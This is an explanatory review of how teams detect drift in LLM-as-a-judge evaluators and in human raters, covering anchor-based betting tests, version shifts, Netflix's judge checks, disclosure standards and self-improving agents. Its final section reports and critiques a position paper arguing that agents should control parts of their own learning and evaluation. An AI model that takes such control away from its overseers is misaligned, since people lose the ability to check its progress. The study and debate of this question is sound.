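The alarm comes at the 64th anchor. For a shop with 10,000 answers a week, 320 answers take a little over five hours.

In practice, the judge's added strictness would vary around 0.15 from anchor to anchor, and this noise slows the bettor down. Suppose the rescaled gap is 0.275 below the baseline on one anchor, 0.125 above it on the next, and keeps alternating. The average is still 0.075 below, but the multipliers are now 1.275 and 0.875, so each pair of anchors multiplies wealth by only 1.116, compared with 1.156 without noise. The bettor now needs 81 anchors, or 405 answers.

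Larger bets reach the threshold sooner when the evidence is consistent. Li's program adjusts the bet based on earlier results and allows bets of up to about 2 when the baseline is near 0.5. Without noise, a bet of 2 would reach the threshold after 33 anchors. But larger bets also lose more when noise makes an anchor's result go against the bet.

A bettor may also have lost wealth before the change. If its wealth has fallen to 0.2, it must grow 500-fold to reach 100, which takes 86 anchors in the noise-free example instead of 64. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) avoids this by starting a new bettor at every step and tracking their combined wealth, so one always starts when the change happens. Its guarantee limits how often false alarms occur on average instead of the chance of ever having one, which may suit a team that plans to monitor its judge for years. In Li's experiments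 the judge changed after only 60 anchor checks, so they provide little evidence of how the method performs after a long period without change.

### Two datasets and two changes of judge

Li tested the method on 1,498 items from each of two public datasets with human ratings. HelpSteer2 contains chatbot responses rated on five criteria, and TL;DR contains summaries of online posts rated on four. Li used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge and studied two real changes. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the judge and gave slightly higher scores, with an average increase of at most 0.07 on any criterion. In the other, the same judge received a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR.

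Li used the stored scores to simulate 60 streams of 1,200 items for each condition, with the change after item 300. The main setup had 200 anchors and re-scored one after every fifth item. The table shows the results, with delays counted in items after the change.

| | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New model: streams in which the method detected a changed judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| New model: median delay | 498 | 555 |
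| Stricter prompt: correct verdicts, guard window of 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt: median delay | 370 | 205 |
| No change: streams in which the method wrongly blamed the judge | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| No change: streams with a false alarm from a repeated significance test | 75% | 67% |

(The abstract gives the result for the stricter prompt on TL;DR as 240 of 240, but the detailed results cover 120 streams.)

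The 60 streams in each condition draw on the same stored scores, so the 60 detections out of 60 show only that the method reliably detects this one replacement of Gemini 3.1 Pro on this dataset. It might miss a smaller or different change. Two of the 60 alarms also seem to have come before the replacement, since Li's comparison with other methods reports a detection rate of 97%.

After every anchor, the repeated test in the last row compared a recent window of gaps with the baseline at the 5% level. Li describes this as standard industry practice. The test appeared to detect changes much faster than the betting method, but on HelpSteer2 it raised an alarm in 16 of the 60 streams before anything changed.

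Li also tried the Page–Hinkley test, a classical method that adds up deviations from the average and raises an alarm when the total becomes too large. Li set its threshold using 60 extra streams in which nothing changed. False alarms fell to 8% on HelpSteer2 and 3% on TL;DR, but the test detected the new model in only 8% of HelpSteer2 streams and 40% of TL;DR streams. The betting method therefore did better than a carefully tuned alternative as well as a badly designed one.

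### Too few anchor checks

With 50 anchors and one check after every 20 items, Li's method detected the new model in only four of 60 streams on each dataset. Infrequent checks probably explain most of the misses. The 900 items after the change allow only 45 checks. The largest shift on HelpSteer2 was 0.072, or 0.036 after rescaling. Even with no noise and a bet of 2, wealth would grow by only 7.2% per check and take 67 checks to reach 100. A team can do this calculation before it starts monitoring, using the smallest change it would want to detect.

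Infrequent checks can also lead to the wrong verdict. In another test, Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used a guard window of 50 items. With the sparse checks, the method wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 98 of 120 streams on HelpSteer2 and 112 of 120 on TL;DR, because the chatbot monitor raised its alarm long before the anchors did. With 200 anchors and a check after every fifth item, these errors fell to zero on HelpSteer2 and six on TL;DR. A shop that samples more of its chatbot's answers therefore needs more frequent anchor checks, or its chatbot monitor will raise an alarm first and the method will attribute changes in the judge to the chatbot.

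A wider guard window gives the anchors more time. Under the stricter prompt, the method wrongly blamed the system in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 streams with a window of 50 items, 18 with a window of 150, and 10 with a window of 300. With the 300-item window, however, the shop must wait for up to 300 more answers before it can conclude that the chatbot is at fault.

### What the correct verdicts include

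When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the judge, the method never wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot. This is weak evidence that the method attributes changes correctly, because the chatbot monitor raises an alarm only when scores fall, and the new judge raised them. A false alarm about the chatbot was therefore very unlikely, regardless of the anchors. The stricter prompt is a better test of attribution because it lowered scores and did set off the chatbot monitor.

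A more lenient judge is still dangerous because it can hide a real decline. In the earlier shop example, the chatbot got worse but the dashboard stayed flat, because an update made the judge pass 26% of bad answers instead of 12%. If the shop had used its 400 labelled answers as anchors, the judge would have passed 314 of them after the update instead of 300. Anchors can therefore reveal a change that the dashboard doesn't show, which is why Li bets in both directions.

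The 110 correct verdicts on HelpSteer2 include 53 streams in which both the judge and the system had changed. Li's rule has no verdict for this case and counts "judge" as correct, on the grounds that nobody should trust the chatbot monitor until the judge is fixed. That is sensible, but it leaves a real fault in the chatbot undiagnosed. After a verdict against the judge, the shop should re-score recent answers with a judge it trusts or have staff label some of them.

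When only the system got worse, the method correctly identified this in 41 of 60 streams on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. It missed most of the others and attributed the decline to the judge in two streams on each dataset. It also detected almost no declines in complexity or verbosity on HelpSteer2, and almost none on mathematics questions. The lack of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is still working well.

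The judge calls cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item, and somewhat more with the widest guard window. A version that cost 21% as much missed most declines in the system. These figures leave out the cost of labelling the anchors, which would probably matter more to the shop. At Li's prices, scoring all 10,000 weekly answers with the strong judge would cost about $16, and 2,000 anchor checks would add about $3. Paying people to label 200 anchors carefully would cost far more.

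### Comparing two known versions

If the shop knows when its judge changed, it can re-score all the anchors at once instead of waiting for them to come up one at a time, and compare each new score with the old judge's score for the same answer. In the example of the lenient update, 14 of the 400 anchor verdicts would change from fail to pass, and none from pass to fail if the judge kept its other verdicts. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all 14 would go the same way only about once in 8,000 times. The comparison is this sensitive because it ignores the many anchors whose verdicts stayed the same.

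Sunkavalli tested this approach on the five pairs of essay judges. Re-scoring 20 essays detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays. Tracking the judge's agreement with people was less efficient, detecting the 133-point drop only 77% of the time with 20 essays. A fall in agreement also does not show whether the judge has become stricter or more lenient.

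This comparison needs only the old judge's scores, so it can detect a change without human labels. The shop needs the labels afterwards to decide whether the new judge is better. If the 14 answers that now pass are bad, the update made the judge worse, but if staff look again and find that they were good all along, it corrected old mistakes.

### Changes that an average can hide

Li's method tracks the average gap, so it can miss a change whose effects cancel out. Suppose an update makes the shop's judge pass eight more of the 100 bad anchors and fail eight more of the 300 good ones. It still passes 300 anchors in total, so the average gap does not change, but the judge now makes 16 more mistakes. The shop could detect this by running separate bets on the good anchors and the bad ones.

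Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found such changes in real judges. They had older and newer versions of three open models score 48 anchors and up to 300 research proposals.

| Change of judge | What happened to the scores | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Mostly a general rise | Adjust the scores |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Weak proposals scored lower and strong ones higher | Re-score everything, or keep the old judge |
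| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals received the same score | Do not use the new judge |

Gemma's scores shifted in opposite directions on weak and strong proposals, and these shifts largely cancelled out, so its average fell by only 0.11 standard deviations, which could be chance. The new Mistral judge still wrote specific comments about each proposal, so someone reading a few of its reviews might not have noticed that its scores had become useless. If a team had used it to select the best 30% of proposals, 59% of the selection would have changed.

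Zhang and Yang recommend making about 200 calls to the judges on anchors before adopting a new judge. A team first checks whether more than half the scores have the same value or the judge barely distinguishes good anchors from flawed ones. It then checks whether the order of the anchors has changed more than it does between two runs of the same judge, and finally whether the average score has changed. Zhang and Yang set these limits partly after seeing their own data, so other teams should treat them as a starting point. On two later pairs of commercial models, the checks indicated a shift that recalibration could address.

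A judge's scores may also shift by a different amount on the anchors than on ordinary items. Gemma became 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors, some of which Zhang and Yang had chosen because they were clearly good or clearly flawed, but only 0.11 stricter on the other proposals. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the shift was smaller on the anchors (0.45) than on the other proposals (0.73). An anchor alarm is good evidence that the judge has changed, but the shop should use a sample of current answers to work out how much to correct its dashboard.

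### What frozen anchors miss

The human labels may go out of date, for instance if the shop's managers start requiring every answer to say how to reach a human. If the shop adds this rule to the judge's instructions, the judge will start failing anchors that staff passed last year, and Li's method will raise an alarm even though the judge is doing what the shop wants. If the shop forgets to add the rule, there will be no alarm, because the judge and the labels both still follow the old standard. The shop therefore has to relabel its anchors and calculate a new baseline whenever its standard changes.

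Anchors also cannot reveal a fault that affects only answers unlike them. If the shop chose all its anchors before it started selling abroad, none of them concerns customs duties. An update could then make the judge pass every answer about customs, right or wrong, without changing any anchor score. Faults limited to rare topics are nearly as hard to detect. If 5% of the anchors concern sale items and the judge's scores rise by 0.3 on those alone, the overall average rises by only 0.015. Li combined all topics in one set of bets because dividing the anchors among topics would leave too few for each.

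An unchanged judge can also become inaccurate when customers start asking new questions, as the shop's judge did with customs duties. The anchors would correctly show that the judge had not changed, so they would not reveal the errors. The chatbot monitor would not reveal them either, because it treats the strong judge's scores as correct.

Only fresh human labels can expose this problem. Landesberg and Narayan's method converts a judge's scores into estimates of trusted scores, and they recommend checking the conversion again for each new system, period or group of users. To do this, a team labels a small sample of current answers and tests whether the average error after conversion is still zero. If it is not, the team recalibrates the judge or stops reporting the score as an absolute level.

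Fresh labels show that something is wrong but not why, so they work best alongside frozen anchors:

| Judge's scores on the frozen anchors | Judge and staff on fresh answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Agree as before | Any change on the dashboard comes from the chatbot or from the mix of questions |
| Changed | Agree less | The judge has changed |
| Unchanged | Agree less | The answers are of a new kind, or staff have changed their standard |
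| Changed | Agree as before | The judge and staff have changed together, or the judge's change does not affect current answers |

### When judge and raters adjust to each other

A practice that seems careful can produce the last row of the table. Suppose staff and the shop's judge label the same 100 new answers every month, and staff can see the judge's verdicts while labeling. Afterwards, the shop discusses the disagreements and rewrites the judge's instructions to match the staff's decisions. Agreement stays at 94% all year, and the shop concludes that its evaluation is stable.

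But agreement measures only the distance between the two. If J is the judge's average score, H is the staff's, and both rise by the same amount d, then

(J + d) − (H + d) = J − H

and the gap does not change. Perhaps the judge is slightly too lenient about vague promises of a refund. Staff see its verdicts, start to find such answers acceptable, and pass more of them. The shop then adjusts the judge to the new labels. If each round raises both pass rates by one point, after a year the judge and staff will pass 87% of answers that they would once have passed 75% of the time, and no comparison between them will show it.

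Li's method avoids this by freezing H. When the judge becomes more lenient, the gap between its verdicts and the old labels grows, even if current staff have become more lenient too. To find out whether staff have changed, the shop can mix some old anchors into their normal work without showing them the earlier labels or the judge's verdicts. If staff now pass answers they failed a year ago, their standard has changed. The change may be deliberate and sensible, but the managers should decide that. The shop should keep the old labels beside the new ones so it can still compare them.

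The baseline needs the same protection. Suppose the judge becomes 0.03 more lenient every three months, too little for the method to detect in that time, and the shop recalculates the baseline from the current judge each quarter. Each quarter shows a shift of only 0.03, but after a year the judge is 0.12 more lenient than at the start. If the shop keeps the original baseline, the small shifts add up to a much larger change for the bets to detect.

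## Judges in use, and people whose criteria change

The experiments in *Who Drifted* used stored scores, so nobody depended on the judge when it changed. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that determine what customers see. In a series of experiments, Netflix showed members a sentence explaining why it had recommended a title, usually by comparing it with something they had already watched. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week. Every explanation had to meet three criteria, and a separate judge checked each one. Netflix keeps the exact criteria confidential.

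When an explanation failed, the judge's reason went back to the writing model as an instruction for the next draft. If the explanation still failed after three retries, Netflix dropped it. More than 75% eventually passed.

### Tuning a judge on reasons

Netflix began with a benchmark of about 900 human-labelled explanations. Writing experts wrote some to illustrate known faults, a language model produced others that narrowly met or missed a criterion, and the rest came from the system itself. About 54% failed, far more than in ordinary output, because the team needed enough bad examples to measure how many the judges caught. Agreement on this benchmark therefore does not show how often the judges are right about ordinary explanations.

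Raters also wrote down why each failed explanation was bad, and Netflix used these reasons to tune each judge's rubric:

1. The judge labels the training examples and gives a reason for each label.
2. Where the judge and the human both failed an explanation, a second language model checks whether they did so for the same reason.
3. A third model rewrites the rubric after reading the examples that the judge mislabelled and those that it failed for the wrong reason.
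4. The cycle repeats, and Netflix keeps the rubric that does best on a separate set of examples.

"Best" means the highest value of

3 × share of bad explanations caught + share of good explanations passed + share of bad explanations caught for the right reason

Catching bad explanations counts most because members see the ones the judge misses, whereas a good explanation that it rejects only goes back for another draft. The judge's reasons also matter because rejecting an explanation for the wrong reason gives the writing model the wrong problem to fix.

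Kong and colleagues compared this method with tuning on labels alone. On one criterion, using reasons caught more bad explanations but passed fewer good ones. On another, the starting rubric was already so good that the methods did equally well. On the third, tuning on labels alone didn't help, while using reasons improved all three measures. The model that compared reasons agreed with trained raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs. But comparing two reasons is easier than judging an explanation, and this model belongs to the same family as the judges, so it may make some of the same mistakes.

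Netflix then ran a five-week trial with tens of millions of members. Those who saw explanations shifted their viewing towards unfamiliar titles by 0.2% and found something to watch in 0.3% more of their sessions. The other group saw no explanations, so the trial suggests that explanations help slightly, but it can't show how much the judges contributed. Measuring that would require a third group that saw explanations no judge had checked.

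### The weekly check

Every week, Netflix drew about 300 explanations, including some that had passed immediately, some that had passed after revision and some that it had dropped. New titles made up more than their usual share. At least three people labelled each explanation, and the majority verdict became the pooled label. Netflix then scored the judge and each rater against the pooled labels, and the system would raise an alert if

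judge's score < mean of the raters' scores − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

Suppose three raters catch 90%, 86% and 82% of the explanations that the majority failed. The mean is 86% and the standard deviation is 4 percentage points, so the floor is 86% − 8% = 78%. A judge would trigger an alert if it caught 77% of these explanations, but not if it caught 80%.

The floor drops when raters become less consistent. Kong and colleagues intended this, because people disagree more in a week of difficult explanations and the judge should not be penalized for that. But a careless rater also lowers the floor. If the third rater's score falls from 0.82 to 0.70, the mean becomes 0.82, the standard deviation 0.106 and the floor 0.61. A judge could then miss more than a third of the bad explanations without triggering an alert. If the three raters instead score 0.87, 0.86 and 0.85, the floor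 rises to 0.84, and a judge that was acceptable last week fails. With only three raters, such swings are often due to chance. Adding a fixed minimum to the moving floor would at least prevent a bad judge from passing because one rater was careless.

The rule also puts the judge at a disadvantage, because Netflix scores each rater against a majority that includes the rater's own vote. In the earlier example, a judge exactly as accurate as three staff members matched their majority on 74% of items, but each of the three would match it on 84%. A held-out baseline would remove the raters' advantage. The rule is too strict for this reason and can be too lenient for another, and the two errors need not cancel out.

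No alert occurred during the five weeks, on the full samples or on new titles, so Netflix never had to retune a judge in response to one. It has tested that part of the system only offline. Kong and colleagues published neither the weekly scores nor the floors, so the lack of alerts could mean that the judges stayed close to the raters or that the floors were low.

The people reading the weekly samples kept finding faults that the agreement scores had not revealed. Whether some explanations were acceptable depended on how confidently the writing model had phrased them. Some compared two stand-up comedy specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultures. Others met every criterion and still read oddly. When such a fault recurs, Netflix's experts revise the labelling guidelines and retune the judges to match.

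Raters and judges both work from these guidelines, so a revision moves both to the same new standard. Agreement before and after the revision is therefore measured against different standards. The weekly labels are also added to the tuning data. Five weeks of samples could add 1,500 labels to the original 900, and the older labels might no longer fit the guidelines after a revision. Kong and colleagues do not describe relabelling them.

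### Why people need to see outputs first

Netflix's experts changed their guidelines after reading more explanations. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) had observed the same behaviour on a small scale in *Who Validates the Validators?*, and named it criteria drift. They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers create evaluators. It suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each, as short programs or instructions for a judge. The developer marks some outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

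Nine people who had built products with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. They had to create checks for a model's answers on 100 tweets. For each tweet, the model was supposed to list up to three well-known people or things, describe each in a sentence, and leave out hashtags.

Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad answer, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two of them at first failed any answer whose list included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

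Participants interpreted the rule about hashtags differently once they saw the answers. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant thought the model should not list Nike at all, while another would accept "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, a program that looked for the symbol, which matched only the second participant's grades. A third participant, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," noticed the ambiguity only after seeing answers of both kinds.

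People therefore needed criteria to mark the answers, but they had to start marking to find out what those criteria were. Nobody had foreseen the "Nike" case, so nobody had decided how to handle it. People's marks can also differ from what they think. One participant twice failed an answer that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with earlier marks.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because people's criteria depended on the outputs they happened to see, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs. They compare this with teachers who revise a marking scheme as they read students' work and then re-mark the earlier papers. Their study could not test whether the criteria would keep changing, since it had one short task and little time for repeated rounds.

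Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in *Who's Keeping Score?*, a study of 12 practitioners with tasks such as screening job applications and ranking patients by urgency. Most worked out their criteria gradually as they read, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. The two studies share three authors and a similar method, so they are not fully independent evidence.

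### Drift, or fitting the examples?

A new criterion may express something a person always cared about, or it may just describe the examples they have read. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raise this question in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such experts' services. Each participant wrote criteria for three prompts, then read three models' answers to each prompt and revised the criteria. Five language models did the same task.

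Experts, ordinary users and models all produced about as many criteria after reading the answers as before. Some of the people's additions corrected mistakes. For example, one dietitian ruled out paleo diets and carb cycling after an answer had recommended them. Other additions resembled the answers. The mathematics teachers wrote no criteria about visual layout before reading, but an average of 1.8 afterwards, and a dietitian began to require a bulleted list of foods below each recommendation. The three groups' criteria also became more alike, as all three wrote about features they had just seen.

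The dietitian probably objected to carb cycling all along but had not thought to mention it. A preference for bulleted lists may have come from the example, and a judge that applied it would fail a good answer written as a paragraph. Szymanski and colleagues compare taking a criterion from an example in this way to overfitting, in which a model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new data.

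Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations because everyone in a field read the same answers. A better test would show different answers to different groups within the field. Criteria that every group added would probably reflect real standards, while criteria that varied with the answers shown would be suspect. Szymanski and colleagues also did not test whether criteria from either stage lead to better scores.

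They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs, and later read some outputs slowly for errors and omissions. Ordinary users can contribute after reading, since they mainly care whether an answer is clear and usable. This is sensible for the shop too, because its returns manager can write down the policy without reading any chatbot answers, but will probably have to read some to discover that they promise refunds in vague language. If the shop keeps both the original list of criteria and the expanded one, it can check later whether the additions help with new answers.

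Experience does not always improve people's criteria. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who rated chatbot answers over several rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. In the second round, they paid more attention to references but tended to give credit for the number of sources instead of checking whether they were genuine and relevant.

### When people rate the same thing twice

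People's ratings also vary when their criteria stay the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each researcher rated one idea, taken from a published paper in their field, in both rounds without being warned that it would repeat.

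The repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher on average the second time, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so this could be chance. Individual ratings varied much more. Retest reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings, and one person's rating had to change by more than 4.4 points to clearly exceed ordinary variation. The weight that researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. The study provides stronger evidence of random inconsistency than of a shift in one direction, although its title refers to drift.

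Zhang and colleagues also tuned an automated evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The ideas it chose scored 0.29 points higher. When they subtracted each researcher's change on the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16, and they concluded that the improvement had not lasted. But the interval around that loss runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the original gain of 0.29. One repeated idea per person is too noisy a control to show whether the improvement lasted. Their advice to repeat some items in every round is still good, and several repeated items would work better than one.

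These results don't contradict Shankar and colleagues, because the researchers at Duke had eight fixed criteria and no opportunity to add any.

Before it alters any labels, the shop needs to find out whether staff are inconsistent or have changed their standard. Suppose staff re-mark 100 old answers without seeing their earlier marks, and ten verdicts change. If five change in each direction, staff are inconsistent, and clearer instructions or more raters would help. If nine of the ten change from fail to pass, staff have probably become more lenient, since a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

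### When to relabel

If the shop changes its rubric, the amount of relabelling depends on the change. Suppose every answer must now tell customers how to reach a human. This can only turn passes into fails, so the shop has to reread just the 300 answers that staff passed, out of 400. If the shop relaxes a requirement instead, only the fails can change, so it rereads those and, if staff recorded their reasons, skips any that also failed on another criterion.

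Staff should answer only the new question, which here is whether the answer includes instructions for reaching a human being. If they judged the 300 passed answers overall again, ordinary inconsistency would turn some of them into fails, while the 100 failed answers could not become passes because nobody would be rechecking them. The pass rate would fall even if the rule had not changed.

A new kind of question, such as one about customs duties, requires new labels for its answers but does not make the old labels wrong.

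*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) documents a case of relabelling. Two annotators labelled 120 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench. They decided separately whether the agent had completed the task, whether it had followed the company's policy, and whether it had been right to change the customer's records or leave them alone. They agreed on policy compliance only 65% of the time. Following a procedure fixed in advance, they met once to clarify the guidelines and decided that an agent complies with the policy if it corrects its own mistake before the conversation ends. Both then independently relabelled policy compliance for all 120 conversations and left the other two sets of labels unchanged.

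Agreement on policy rose to 74%, but kappa fell from 0.32 to 0.31. Both annotators now called at least 69% of the conversations compliant, so the agreement expected by chance rose from about 49% to 63%. The new rule may have settled some cases, but there is no sign that the annotators got better at telling compliant conversations from non-compliant ones. Im did not keep holding meetings until agreement reached a target, which would have made the final figure overstate how reliable the guidelines were.

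The separate labels also exposed a weakness in the judges that an overall verdict could have hidden. In 11 conversations, the agent changed a customer's records when the policy forbade it. The main judge passed all 11, even though its two verdicts matched on 98.2% of the conversations in the full study.

Im kept the original labels and a record of every change to the guidelines. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) similarly advises researchers to keep both versions when a correction is uncertain, note the reason for each change, and recalculate agreement after every round of revision.

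### Scores under two versions of a rubric

Suppose the shop introduces the rule about reaching a human being in March and changes the chatbot so that it nearly always gives the telephone number. In June, staff mark samples of answers from January and June under both versions of the rubric:

| | January's answers | June's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old rubric: share passed | 75% | 76% |
| New rubric: share passed | 60% | 74% |

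The chatbot improved between January and June, by one point on the old rubric and by 14 on the new one. The dashboard shows a fall from 75% to 74% because it used the old rubric in January and the new one in June. The shop can compare the two months only within a row, where the rubric is the same.

The shop also cannot convert old scores into new ones by subtracting a fixed amount. Scores under the two rubrics differ by 15 points on January's answers and by two on June's, because the gap depends on how many answers leave out the telephone number. The shop should therefore store old answers as well as old scores. Whenever the rubric changes, it can rescore a sample of the old answers and start a new line on the dashboard.

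Even a small change in wording can create a new version of a judge. *Who Drifted* compared two prompts with the same model, list of criteria, and scale from 0 to 4. The stricter prompt reserved 4 for flawless work and told the judge to choose the lower score when undecided between two. These changes lowered most of the scores.

A judge may also fail to apply a revised rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this with 1,000 medical conversations, keeping each conversation and response the same but reversing the meaning of the criterion. A judge that followed the rubric would have reversed every verdict, but the one tested did so for only 16.8% of the pairs in one set and 32.2% in the other. A few of these failures may be due to badly written reversals, because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them and the researchers checked only some by hand. Even so, a team that relabels its data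 should compare its judge with the new labels.

### What developers should disclose

Outsiders can assess an automated score only if the developer says how it checked the evaluator. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for such disclosure in the reports that AI companies publish about new models. The first version of the standard covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities that people might misuse. It has 28 items, each worth one point for full compliance and half a point for partial compliance.

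When a judge scores a model's answers, the developer should disclose:

| Subject | For partial credit | For full credit, also |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Which model it is | Whether and how the developer modified it |
| Judging process | The rubric and instructions, in brief | An example prompt, and how the developer combined repeated scores |
| Validation | Whether the developer compared the judge with human experts, with another automated judge or with nothing; for experts, their number and qualifications | A measure of agreement, and whether the comparison covered all the answers or only some |

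Another item covers who wrote the rubric and how the developer checked its quality. If people rather than an automated judge scored the answers, the developer should report how well they agreed with one another.

The standard does not apply to Netflix's paper, which is not a model report. The paper describes in detail how Netflix checks its judges, but it does not name the judge model or the criteria. It reports the judges' agreement with human labels only as an improvement over the starting rubric, so readers cannot tell how accurate the judges are.

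The standard assesses how completely a developer reports an evaluation, not how good the evaluation is. A developer that never validated its judge can still earn full credit for that item by briefly explaining why. This rewards honesty, and readers can decide how far to trust the score, but a high total on the standard does not mean that the judge is accurate.

A correlation with human scores also does not show whether a judge is consistently too strict. In McCaslin and colleagues' model answer, three experts score 192 of 1,920 responses, and their scores have a Spearman correlation of about 0.8 with the judge's. That correlation would be the same if the judge took an extra five points off every response. Suppose a developer treats any score below 60% as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the true score is 63% and the judge takes off five points, the developer will wrongly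 conclude that the capability is absent. A report that uses such a threshold should therefore include the judge's average error as well as a correlation.

None of the items on judges covers when the developer made the comparison or which version of the rubric it used. A developer could revise its rubric, report agreement measured under the old one, and still receive full credit for validation.

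## The case for agents that monitor their own learning

Netflix's experts revised their guidelines because they kept reading explanations and noticing faults that the criteria missed. A system that keeps learning may need such revisions more often than people can make them. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that AI agents should take over part of the supervision of their own learning. Their position paper is mainly about how agents improve, but its central argument also applies to the criteria that people and programs use to score agents.

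### Three parts of metacognitive learning

Developmental psychologists were the first to study metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. In metacognitive learning, one process learns from tasks while a higher-level process assesses, plans and adjusts that learning. Liu and van der Schaar divide the higher-level process into three parts. Suppose the shop's chatbot now rewrites its own instructions every week, using the judge's verdicts on its answers:

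- Metacognitive knowledge covers the agent's abilities, the demands of its tasks and the available ways of learning. The chatbot's records might show that it gets 90% of questions about returns right but only 40% of those about customs duties.
- Metacognitive planning decides what to learn and how. The chatbot might choose to work on customs duties, and to study the official rules instead of its own past answers.
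- Metacognitive evaluation tracks progress and assesses the method of learning. If a week with the rules raises the customs figure to 55%, and a week with past answers had raised it by only two points, the chatbot should continue with the rules.

Correcting one bad answer would not count, because it does not change how the chatbot learns. A weekly progress chart that influences no later decision would not count either. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (2026) counts monitoring as metacognitive only if its results are available for later evaluation or control. Using those results may be the harder step. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) points out that a model can have signals about its own reliability and still not use them to choose its actions.

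### Who controls the learning

Liu and van der Schaar call metacognitive learning intrinsic when the agent controls it and extrinsic when a fixed, human-designed loop does. The distinction depends on who makes the decisions during learning, not on who wrote the program, since people build every agent. Control is extrinsic if the shop's software always picks the topic with the lowest pass rate, and intrinsic if the chatbot weighs its records and picks a topic itself, even though the shop told it to.

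In one of their examples, control is almost entirely extrinsic. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a small model, GPT-J, answer questions and write out its reasoning. Their program kept the reasoning whenever the final answer matched the known answer. When the model was wrong, the program gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. The program then trained the original model on everything it had kept, and used the result for the next round. On five-choice questions about everyday knowledge, accuracy reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained only on answers.

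*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 more control in the video game Minecraft. People wrote the overall goal, to discover as many diverse things as possible. GPT-4 proposed each next task based on its inventory, its surroundings and lists of the tasks it had completed and failed. It then wrote a program to carry out the task and revised the program after errors. A second copy of GPT-4 decided whether the task was complete, and successful programs went into a library of skills.

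| Part | STaR | Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of abilities and tasks | The model makes no assessment | GPT-4 uses its record of successes and failures |
| Planning what to learn | People supply the questions | GPT-4 picks tasks under a goal that people wrote |
| Planning how to learn | Fixed loop | Fixed loop |
| Evaluating success on a task | Match with a known answer | Verdict from a second copy of GPT-4 |
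| Evaluating the method of learning | None | None |

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as rival agents. It found 93% fewer when a program picked the tasks at random, and 73% fewer without the second copy's verdicts. The second copy still made mistakes, sometimes failing to recognise that spider string in the inventory meant the agent had beaten a spider.

Voyager also did better when it chose its own tasks than when it followed a sequence people had designed, which Liu and van der Schaar treat as evidence for letting the agent control its learning. But the human sequence did not adjust to the agent's current situation. Voyager's advantage may have come from adapting to the agent's progress, which a fixed rule could also do.

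Comparing Voyager with STaR cannot settle the question either, because they differ in model, task and training method. Liu and van der Schaar's third case study simulates the daily lives of characters in a small virtual world and is not mainly about learning to solve problems. They call their observations preliminary and ask for systematic studies.

### When a fixed measure stops working

Their objection to fixed loops leads to an argument about validity:

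1. A fixed measure of success relies on assumptions about the tasks and the agent's abilities.
2. Tasks and abilities both change as an agent improves.
3. The measure still produces scores after its assumptions fail, and those scores may look normal.
4. Somebody or something must therefore check the measure as well as the scores.

Liu and van der Schaar make the first two points about learning mechanisms in general, including measures of success. The last two points extend their reasoning to evaluation. Liu and van der Schaar do not offer a statistical test for deciding when a criterion has become invalid.

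STaR shows how a change of task can undermine a measure. It keeps reasoning that leads to a right answer, on the assumption that a right answer indicates better reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found that this worked well for addition, where faulty working nearly always produces a wrong total. But on five-choice questions a guess is right about 20% of the time, so faulty reasoning can be kept.

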